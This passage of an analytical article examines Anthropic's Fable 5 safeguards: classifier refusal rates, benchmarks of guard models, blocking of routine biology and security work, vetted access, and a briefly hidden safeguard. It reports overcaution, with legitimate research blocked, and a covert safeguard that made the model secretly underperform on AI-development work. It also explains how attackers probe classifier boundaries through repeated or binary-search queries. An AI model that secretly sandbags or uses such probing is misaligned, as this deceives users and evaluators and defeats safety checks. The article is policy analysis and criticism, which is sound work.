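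Anthropic's comparison of refusal rates is much less convincing. The post reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of queries. If conversations averaged 7.6 queries and none had more than one blocked query, the two figures would reflect the same refusal rate. But the older system covered only chemical weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs against the wider range, so the newer system's task was probably harder. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

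The 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own version of the older design is a better baseline. The final system refused about a third fewer queries than that, but more than the two designs before it. The last step, replacing the small language model with a probe, cut computation by a factor of eight, while refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, or 14 more per 100,000 queries. That may well be a good tradeoff. Some of these differences could come from changes in traffic if the designs ran at different times.

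In the red-teaming comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the older design and the exchange classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. If the thresholds were the same in both places, matching the classifiers' refusal rates on a public dataset didn't match their rates for real users.

The post also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. Requests for help with weapons are presumably so rare that nearly all the refusals were mistakes, but someone would have to read the flagged queries to know.

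The evidence that the new design is harder to break is weaker than the table might suggest. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the older one, chance would still produce a gap this favourable about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger when the three newer designs are pooled. Together they had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. Both estimates assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't when one person sends thousands. The contests also changed over time, with higher rewards, some new questions, and more guidance for participants on what counted as success. Most of those changes should have made the later systems easier to break, which makes the results somewhat more impressive.

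Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends heavily on who is looking. No bounty participant found one for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic also mentions in its post that one universal jailbreak was found in a bounty programme for the first-generation system. Sharma and colleagues report none, so the two accounts probably cover different programmes.

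The saving in compute is so large that errors of this kind hardly affect it. The lower refusal rate is believable but modest. Both results are one developer's own measurements, for one group of weapons and the general mix of Claude traffic. They are a poor guide to Fable 5, because its classifiers cover more subjects and Anthropic deliberately set them to block more.

### Outside tests of guard models

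Outsiders can't run Anthropic's classifiers separately, so they mostly test guard models, which are classifiers that anyone can download and place in front of a chatbot. Harsh and colleagues at the company Domyn tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples. The models caught between 16% and 84% of the harmful samples, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Harsh and colleagues removed material on weapons, terrorism and cybercrime, so the test doesn't cover the subjects that constitutional classifiers are designed for.

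Its false-positive rates may also be too high to represent ordinary use. All the safe samples came from one dataset, which an automated tool had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1, and Harsh and colleagues counted anything up to 0.5 as safe. About four-fifths of these samples scored above 0.3, so most of the "harmless" text was borderline. A classifier that flags 46% of it might flag far less of an ordinary user's traffic.

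*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a smaller comparison that Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models tested. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The comparison covers 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and also measures delay, which refusal rates don't capture. A check on the user's input can run alongside the main model, so the user may not notice it. A check on the answer may have to hold back text until the classifier has read it, which slows every request, including those that pass. The comparison tested the guard models only on users' prompts, so it doesn't measure how well they catch harmful answers.

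General tests like these can miss problems in particular fields, as *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued about earlier guard-model benchmarks. In biology, for example, Latch's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six guard models on 33 dangerous tasks and 40 routine ones. Latch offers biosecurity benchmarks, audits and red-teaming to AI labs, so it has a commercial interest in finding weak safeguards, but its results are detailed enough to be useful. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the dangerous tasks, the most of any model, but also blocked 55% of the routine ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the dangerous ones.

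One of the six, Mistral's Shieldstral, gives each request a score, and the user sets the threshold for blocking. Its average score was 0.005 for the dangerous tasks and 0.072 for the routine ones. In a random pair of one dangerous and one routine task, the dangerous one scored higher only about 41% of the time. A threshold helps only if harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, so no threshold could have made Shieldstral effective on these tasks.

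Latch found that the guard models blocked routine tasks most often when the tasks mentioned a well-known disease or hazard. Five of the six models blocked work on a gene drive against malaria, and four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. The dangerous tasks often had a hidden purpose, so a model that reacts to alarming words would miss them. The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, but the pattern is clear enough to concern biologists.

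As Latch points out, these results don't describe the closed systems of companies such as Anthropic. Most of the six guard models had no special training on biological weapons, and they were given only the request, with any data files pasted in. A closed system may also use probes, check the model's answer, and rely on refusals trained into the model. The open models' failures show that the task is difficult, but a classifier built for it could do much better.

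Latch has also tested closed systems from the outside. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), its benchmark of 107 biology tasks, found refusal rates of 7% to 74% on routine tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones, and in most, API blocks outnumbered model refusals. Latch couldn't tell which part of a closed system caused an API block, so the benchmark measures the combined effect of the safeguards rather than the effect of any one classifier.

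Rates this high are compatible with Anthropic's 0.05% figure. If one query in 1,000 concerned biology of this kind and a classifier blocked half of those queries, it would block 0.05% of all traffic. Separate figures for biologists, measured on tasks that others can also run, would show how often their work is blocked. But according to *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 frontier models on biology prompts, developers' claims of fewer false refusals in science rest on "no shared evidence base".

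## Setting the blocking boundary and handling flagged requests

A classifier gives each request a score, and its developer has to decide which scores are high enough to flag and what the user gets when a request is flagged. The two decisions depend on each other, because a developer can accept flagging more harmless requests if each mistake inconveniences the user less.

### Refusing, diverting, verifying and logging

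Refusal gives an attacker the least help, but it is also the worst outcome for an honest user, particularly partway through a long task. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, Fable scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch post for the September version.

Diverting a flagged request to a weaker model still gives the user a response. Anthropic argued in June that a response from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". But an attacker gets that response too, so the fallback model has to be too weak to help do much damage in the relevant field. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

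This condition becomes harder to meet as ordinary models improve. CVE Rediscovery is Anthropic's test of whether a model can find software flaws that others have already published. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3% of them, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from two months earlier. This may be why Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 is newer than both. A security engineer who pays for the latest Fable can therefore have flagged requests answered by a much older model.

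For later releases, Anthropic published a few scores for both versions of the same model, which give some idea of what users lose overall. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its usual safeguards on. Anthropic acknowledges that interventions probably lowered Fable's results. A 5-point gap would matter to a programmer, although chance may explain part of it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. That gap is too small to be meaningful, since the standard error on this benchmark was about 4 points per model in September.

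Diversion also makes work harder to reproduce, because two runs of the same analysis may use different models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis that matters.

A developer can instead ask users to prove who they are. Verification helps most when the same request is fine from one person and dangerous from another, since no classifier can distinguish the two cases from the words alone. Users have to complete paperwork and wait for approval, and the developer has to pay staff to check applications and guard against stolen accounts.

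Finally, the developer can answer the request and keep a record. The user loses only some privacy, but the first harmful answers will get through. This is reasonable for an attack that takes hundreds of requests, because someone may notice the pattern before the attack succeeds, but it is a poor choice when a single answer could do most of the damage.

### Where the line should fall

Some simple arithmetic shows how the response affects the boundary. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the extra harm if the strong model answers a harmful request instead of the fallback model, and B the loss to an honest user whose request the classifier diverts. Diverting is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as

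p > B / (B + H)

If H is 10,000 times as large as B, the developer should divert any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests close to that line are harmless. If the developer refused requests instead, and a refusal were five times as bad for honest users as a diversion, the line would move to about 1 in 2,000. This ignores any help that the fallback model gives attackers. The developer can therefore justify a stricter boundary with fallback than with refusal.

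These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. H is especially uncertain for biological weapons, where a developer weighs a very unlikely catastrophe against frequent small annoyances. The developer also chooses B on behalf of its users and may well set it too low.

### Fable 5's launch settings

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it widened this set in June because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky biological research and because models had become better at real scientific work.

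In the main example, Anthropic asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in some gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task specifically. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. This is fairly good evidence that the old, narrow boundary was out of date, but much weaker evidence that almost any biology question is risky. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this context.

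Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains the new boundary, which sorts requests into four groups: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use, and clearly harmful. The classifier is meant to catch the last two. The safety margin consists of very likely benign requests that Anthropic also blocks deliberately.

A margin allows for ordinary classifier mistakes and makes disguises less useful. Someone planning a weapon can present the work as vaccine research, which is plausible because making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. If the boundary lies exactly at the edge of dual-use work, an attacker needs only a slightly more innocent description to cross it.

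Anthropic says it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", which is closer to a ban on the subject than a safety margin. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the safeguards could divert some legitimate science and security work.

The estimate that under 5% of sessions involve a fallback came from early data. It counts every session with at least one fallback, whether or not the request was harmful. Because it averages over all users, the figure can be that low even if nearly all biology requests are blocked. *Claude Fable 5: what we know so far*, by the security firm CovertSwarm, makes the same point about security work, which it says falls within that 5%.

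The 30-day retention rule gives Anthropic a second chance to catch what the classifiers miss. Anthropic says it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. The rule also applies to customers who reach the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looks at the data and to delete nearly all of it after 30 days.

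Some businesses found this harder to accept than the blocking. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that "safety monitoring" was now close to "potential government visibility". The Initial Report (2026) relayed a second-hand claim that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule.

Anthropic has since developed an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores prompts and answers on its own cloud infrastructure, where automated monitoring checks them, and by default the customer does any human review. This protects privacy well, but it probably works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. According to Help Net Security, the system was still in private beta in November, and eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 without any retention until they adopted the new system. For those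 customers, Anthropic has for now given up a protection it required of everyone in June.

### Diverted users and the argument from delay

Users soon reported that harmless requests had been blocked. These anecdotes can't show how often mistakes happened, because people are more likely to publicise an absurd block than normal use.

*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8. The same question got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the security magazine CSO that Fable had diverted his routine work, including incident response (dealing with a break-in after it happens), detection and basic forensics. These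 tasks are all mainly defensive.

Some frustrating diversions happen even when the classifier is right. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, tested Fable on attacks he had permission to carry out. In Information Age's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*, he said that it handed every turn to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic had said it would. He counted this as a success for the safeguard. The classifier had correctly identified an attack, but it had no way to detect that the system's owner had agreed to it. Better training wouldn't solve this problem, though it would have helped the person asking about protein.

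Anthropic argues that the wide margin was better than holding Fable 5 back until the biology classifier was more precise, which would have delayed the model for everyone by "weeks or months". The more precise classifier arrived 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate, although Anthropic suspended access to the model for part of that time. The improvement might have taken even longer without a launch, since Anthropic retained data partly to find false positives in real traffic.

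The argument is convincing for programmers, who got a stronger model about two months sooner. It's less convincing for biologists, because Anthropic could also have opened a vetted route for scientists on launch day, so that the wide margin applied only to people it hadn't checked. In June Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join such a programme "in the coming weeks". It announced its first participants on 1 September, 12 weeks after the launch.

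### The biology revision of August 2026

Anthropic described the August revision in enough detail that another developer could follow the same procedure:

1. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the harmless uses in much more detail.
2. It asked a range of experts, inside and outside the company, to comment on the new rules.
3. It produced new training data based on those rules.
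4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content while letting more harmless requests through.

It makes sense to rewrite the rules before retraining the classifier, because the developer can then decide which subjects to release, and retraining gives the classifier a chance to learn which requests are now allowed and which are still blocked. If the developer only raises the blocking threshold, the system lets through whatever the old classifier flagged with the least confidence, including some harmful requests.

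After the update, Fable could interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare workers with more clinical tasks. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update removed much of the safety margin but kept the block on dual-use work.

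In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. In September, the company described the same figure more narrowly, saying that the safeguards fired 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If half of the original fallbacks came from elementary questions, cutting those by 85% would reduce all biology fallbacks by only about 43%. A biologist can't tell from either statement how much fallbacks fell in their own work, and for professional research they may have hardly fallen at all.

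More importantly, Anthropic's post gives no miss rate before or after the revision, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content. The fallback figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier misses. If the launch classifier diverted 9,500 of 10,000 biology requests, an 85% cut would leave 1,425 diversions. If ten of the 10,000 requests were harmful, those diversions could include all ten or only five, and the cut would still be 85%.

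Anthropic could have published a miss rate without revealing its rules. It would also need to show how well the classifier resists people trying to fool it, because every new exception gives attackers something to imitate. Once the classifier allows clinical questions, for example, an attacker has more reason to pose as a doctor. Anthropic says it requires its classifiers to resist jailbreaks, but the August post reports no such test of the revised classifier. It also omits the number of test requests, the absolute rate of fallbacks, and the names of the experts.

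The revision didn't necessarily make Fable more dangerous. The launch boundary was so wide that Anthropic could probably stop blocking a lot of ordinary medicine and school biology at very little risk. But outsiders have to take the safety part of the claim on trust.

### Changes up to Fable 5.2

In September, Anthropic moved the cybersecurity boundary to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. It said this was part of the reason that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Some of the expected reduction therefore came from a change of policy rather than a more accurate classifier.

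This may well have been the right decision, since defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. But the same post describes the 60% as a cut in false positives, which depends on which policy defines a false positive. A request to search a program for flaws was a correct block under the June policy but would be a false positive under the September one. Comparing false-positive rates over time requires applying the same policy to both versions.

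| Version | Biology requests it diverts | Cybersecurity requests it diverts | Change that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | Almost all, to Opus 4.8 | Exploitation and offensive tasks in a broad sense, to Opus 4.8 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5, revised 7 August | Dual-use and professional research, to Opus 5 | Outside this revision | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
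| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Life-science research and development, to Opus 5 | Penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning of compiled programs, to Opus 4.8 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | Most biology research, to Opus 5 | High-risk tasks such as penetration testing and exploit generation, to Opus 4.8 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

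The November figure combines drops of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and about 40% in biology blocks, measured in early testing across three of Anthropic's products. If nearly all blocks fell into those two fields, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%), so programmers and security staff probably gained the most. If the September and November cybersecurity figures measure the same thing, cybersecurity interventions have fallen to about 16% of their earlier level (0.4 × 0.4).

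Anthropic says API customers still have to set up fallback themselves, so a request that gets an answer in Claude's app may get a refusal in a product built on the API.

### Vetted access

A security tester authorized to attack a system may type the same request as a criminal, and a vaccine researcher may type the same request as someone growing a pathogen for a weapon. A boundary based only on the text can't allow the legitimate user's request while blocking the other's. Vetted access addresses this by setting a different boundary for users who have been checked.

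Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies that defend networks or maintain critical software. By June the project had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Those partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted.

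Anthropic created the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. In June, it planned to remove Fable's biology and chemistry safeguards for a few researchers and leave the cyber safeguards on. By September, it was offering Mythos 5.1 with safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities", which suggests a looser boundary instead of none. Lifting restrictions in only one field is a good way to limit the damage if a dishonest biologist gets through the checks, because they still can't use the model to break into a hospital's network.

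A separate Cyber Verification Program covers security work. In September it offered only Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, but by November organisations could apply through it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded.

Anthropic also lets some customers use Mythos without vetting them for access. Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches, runs on Mythos 5.2, and Help Net Security reported that Claude Enterprise customers could use the product even if they were outside the Cyber Verification Program. The product itself limits what users can ask for. This approach seems promising for routine defensive work, although it won't help a researcher whose task doesn't fit the product.

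OpenAI has made a similar division. It limits the cyber features of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and said at the model's September launch that it planned to offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. It also has a model, GPT-6 Cyber, that can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

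### Who still has no access

Vetted programmes start small, which limits their early benefits. Chris Boehm, a technology executive at the security company Zero Networks, argued for Fable's public release, telling Help Net Security that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". But Fable diverted most of the security work he had in mind, so the public version did much less for defenders in June than his argument implies. Allowing vulnerability searches in September probably helped more defenders than adding another hundred Glasswing partners would have.

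Access has also depended on location. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. The life-sciences programme was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs. A European vaccine laboratory with an ordinary project therefore had to use Opus instead.

Verification probably also favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. An independent researcher who finds flaws in their spare time, or a biologist at a three-person start-up, may struggle to provide evidence that a large company could supply easily. *Made with Fable 5.1* doesn't give the number of participants or the acceptance rate, so it's hard to tell how many legitimate applicants the programmes turn away. A well-funded attacker, however, may be able to set up a convincing company. Stricter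 checks would stop more of these attackers but also exclude more legitimate applicants with weak paperwork.

Anthropic also has a conflict of interest in biology, because it decides when other drug researchers may use a tool that its own scientists already have. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic reported results from its own work with Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledged that its most capable model was blocking life-science research tasks at the time. The company intends to run its own drug programmes and has built a laboratory for physical experiments, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, although a spokesperson said the laboratory wasn't specifically for drug discovery. There's no evidence that Anthropic delayed access to benefit its own research, and the US government's part in the access programme may be some check on it. Publishing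 the admission criteria and waiting times would make the suspicion easier to dismiss.

People who build AI models, by contrast, have no verification programme for their work. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling the user, but switched to visible fallback after an outcry. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic later trained limits into Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that vetting couldn't lift, leaving some of their AI development skills roughly level with Opus 5.5's.

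## Telling users when a safeguard has changed the answer

The safeguard that secretly weakened Fable 5's answers on AI development lasted only about two days. The episode is a good case for judging whether a developer can justify hiding a safeguard, because Anthropic explained its reasons and its critics replied in detail.

### The safeguard of 9 June

The target was "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training) and the systems that spread training over many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic has since replaced this part of the system card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original in full.

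Anthropic gave three examples of ways to weaken the answers, but didn't specify which it used or how much worse the answers would be. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding instructions that the user never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations to encourage or discourage a behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone, so a developer can apply the change to only some requests.

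Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This estimate applies only to the hidden version, because Anthropic gave none when it rewrote the description on 11 June for the visible one. The 0.03% is also unrelated to the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged in their trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

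The safeguard could still affect a large share of requests from a few customers. If the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03% / 0.1%). They were probably heavier users than most, which would lower the share, to 3% if they produced 1% of traffic.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic left AI development out of the list of areas its classifiers covered and promised that users would "be informed whenever this occurs". It disclosed the hidden safeguard only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he believed Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind.

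### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it feared speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop companies willing to break it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson also cited national security after the reversal. The US and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in slowing its competitors, but none of these reasons explains the secrecy.

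Anthropic explained the secrecy on 11 June in a post from ClaudeDevs, its X account for developers. The post circulated under the title *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Until the classifier improves, the developer has to block more harmless requests to keep attackers out. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so it can target a narrower set of requests. Anthropic said hiding the safeguards had let it release Fable quickly "with very few false positives".

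A notice helps an attacker find out which requests trigger a safeguard. Suppose someone writes 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from plainly harmless to plainly forbidden, and the safeguard flags every version past some point in the list. They send the middle version, rule out half the list based on whether a notice appears, and repeat with the remaining half. This finds the boundary in about ten tries, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

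Real attacks are messier, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking that also uses information from each block. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, the method repeatedly revises prompts based on whether the classifier flags them and can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

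Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the answers whether the model has been weakened. If Fable normally completes a task 80% of the time and the weakened version completes it 50% of the time, the attacker needs about 13 attempts to detect the difference (with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real weakening). The ten-step search then takes roughly 130 queries. Someone also has to grade each answer, which is slow if the fault is a subtle bug. This extra work is an obstacle, but it would hardly stop a well-funded lab.

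If the safeguard lowers the success rate only to 75%, each step takes about 420 attempts, so a hidden safeguard is harder to detect when it weakens the model only slightly. But such a slight weakening would also do little to hold back a competitor.

Two readers of the essay disagreed about how long the weakening would stay secret. One expected Chinese developers to learn the pattern within hours. The other replied that people who have never seen the unweakened model may struggle to recognise the weakened one. This is a fair point, but developers could still compare Fable's work on training pipelines with its work on similar software, or with Opus 4.8's work on the same pipelines.

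The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards too, if hidden ones are harder to beat. Anthropic had spent months improving its visible safeguards before the launch, so perhaps its classifier for AI development wasn't ready to withstand probing. In that case, the main benefit of secrecy was an earlier release.

### The case against hiding it

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He said he couldn't trust Fable in his own field, building models. He found the visible filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well.

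Anthropic's estimate implies that 99.97% of traffic was unaffected. That should reassure most users, but an engineer debugging a training pipeline could be affected far more often. Suppose the safeguard weakened the answers to 5% of the engineer's requests, and that weakened answers were wrong half the time, compared with 10% for normal ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 25 of the 50 weakened ones and 95 of the 950 normal ones would be wrong. About a fifth of the wrong answers would be weakened ones, and the engineer couldn't tell them from ordinary mistakes.

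Evaluators would face the same problem. When a safeguard is visible, they can at least decide how to count the answers it affects. Vals AI, which benchmarks AI models, published two scores for Fable 5 on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the scores as 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. If a hidden safeguard had weakened those answers, Vals would have had one misleading score and no way to correct it. An academic paper on how well models write training code could also report a weakness that Anthropic had added on purpose.

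Secrecy also removes a way of finding mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users' complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, but nobody can complain about a flag they can't see. Outsiders also might not notice if the safeguard were extended to more subjects. Almost all the AI safety researchers the essay's author spoke to couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger it, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all.

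Anthropic could still have reviewed flagged requests itself, since it retained 30 days of traffic. But a reviewer may not be able to tell a safety researcher's experiment from a competitor's, and a researcher unaware of the safeguard would have had no reason to explain the experiment. Anthropic's claim that the hidden safeguard had very few false positives is hard to assess, because the company published no false-positive rate and outsiders couldn't have measured one.

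Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* identifies a likely conflict between the hidden safeguard and Anthropic's published rules. Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It rules out "deceptively sandbagging", or secretly underperforming on purpose. The safeguard made Claude do roughly that, even though Anthropic had trained it to do the opposite.

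Forethought, a research organisation, worries that companies could use the same techniques to make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or to change the answers it gives to one political party or person. Governments could also pressure companies into doing this. Forethought offers no evidence that anyone has done so, but the concern is reasonable because a company can make such changes quickly, apply them to very few people and reverse them before anyone notices.

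*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted several other critics who objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding everyone else back. He thought this both advances the frontier and concentrates power.

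Howard's objection applies equally to a visible safeguard. Competitors who see a notice learn that Anthropic is withholding its best model, but they still don't get the model. Disclosure can resolve the dispute over trust, but it can't settle who should be allowed to use AI to build AI.

### The reversal and its cost

Anthropic announced the change late on 10 June California time (11 June UTC). A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

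ClaudeDevs warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while Anthropic improved the classifiers. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez only that the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work", which could be true even if false positives rose greatly from a very low starting point.

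One commenter on the essay had already run into the new fallback while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. They said Opus's work was so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told. One anecdote can't show how common mistaken switches were, but the notice at least let this user report the error or try again.

The extra false positives were probably worth accepting. When a false positive is visible, the user has to retry or gets a weaker answer from a model they can identify. A hidden one could put a fault into training code that takes weeks to find, and the possibility of hidden ones makes people doubt answers that no safeguard has changed. The tradeoff might be different if an immediate notice helped someone build a weapon, but Anthropic had chosen to tell users even for biology and cybersecurity.

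The critics were only partly satisfied. Lambert praised Anthropic for changing course quickly but said this did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### What to disclose, and where

The most basic form of disclosure is a notice in the product. According to Anthropic's help text, as quoted by Constellation Research, users see a notice when the model switches and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Someone who overlooks the notice could spend an afternoon using Opus while believing it was Fable, so every answer needs the label, not just the first one after the switch. One user complained to ClaudeDevs about having to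 stop, reselect Fable and retry each time.

Software that uses the API needs the same information in a form it can process. A reason code with a broad category, such as frontier AI development, is enough for an honest engineer to appeal the decision or choose another tool. ClaudeDevs directed API users to an appeal form and users of Claude's apps to feedback buttons and commands.

The developer should generally keep the classifier's exact score private. An attacker who sees the score can tell whether each rewording is closer to passing, even while every version is still blocked. Telling users only which category triggered the safeguard reveals much less, although any notice reveals some information.

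Delaying the notice that a safeguard has changed an answer would do little against a determined attacker, who could send 1,000 versions of a request at once and wait for the notices. Meanwhile, honest users would rely on answers they didn't know were weaker. Monitoring for accounts that send many near-identical requests seems a better way to counter probing, because it doesn't require misleading anyone.

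Each answer should include the name of the model that produced it. In Claude Code, Anthropic logged each switch between models as a separate event, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators had to search for these events to find out which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, but without the logs the evaluators would have had only the combined score of 22.0%. Since a switch can happen partway through a task, the record has to name the model for each step.

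Developers should also keep a versioned log of changes to their safeguards. They can retune a classifier at any time, so a benchmark result for the deployed configuration (the model with all the safeguards users encounter) is accurate only for the date it was measured. The log should give the date of each change, the subjects affected, and the share of requests flagged before and after.

Anthropic's changelog of 11 June notes that the company changed the AI-development safeguard, but the rewritten section omits the original methods and the 0.03% estimate. Readers who want those details now have to rely on people who copied the old text. Keeping earlier versions of system cards available would fix this with very little effort.

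Forethought suggests that companies also pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that change answers only under certain conditions. An employee who discovered one would then have clear grounds to report it. But Anthropic had technically disclosed the June safeguard, so Forethought adds that disclosure must be prominent. Forethought proposes a "system spec", a public description of how the whole system should behave, including the components around the model. Such promises offer fairly weak protection until outsiders can verify them.

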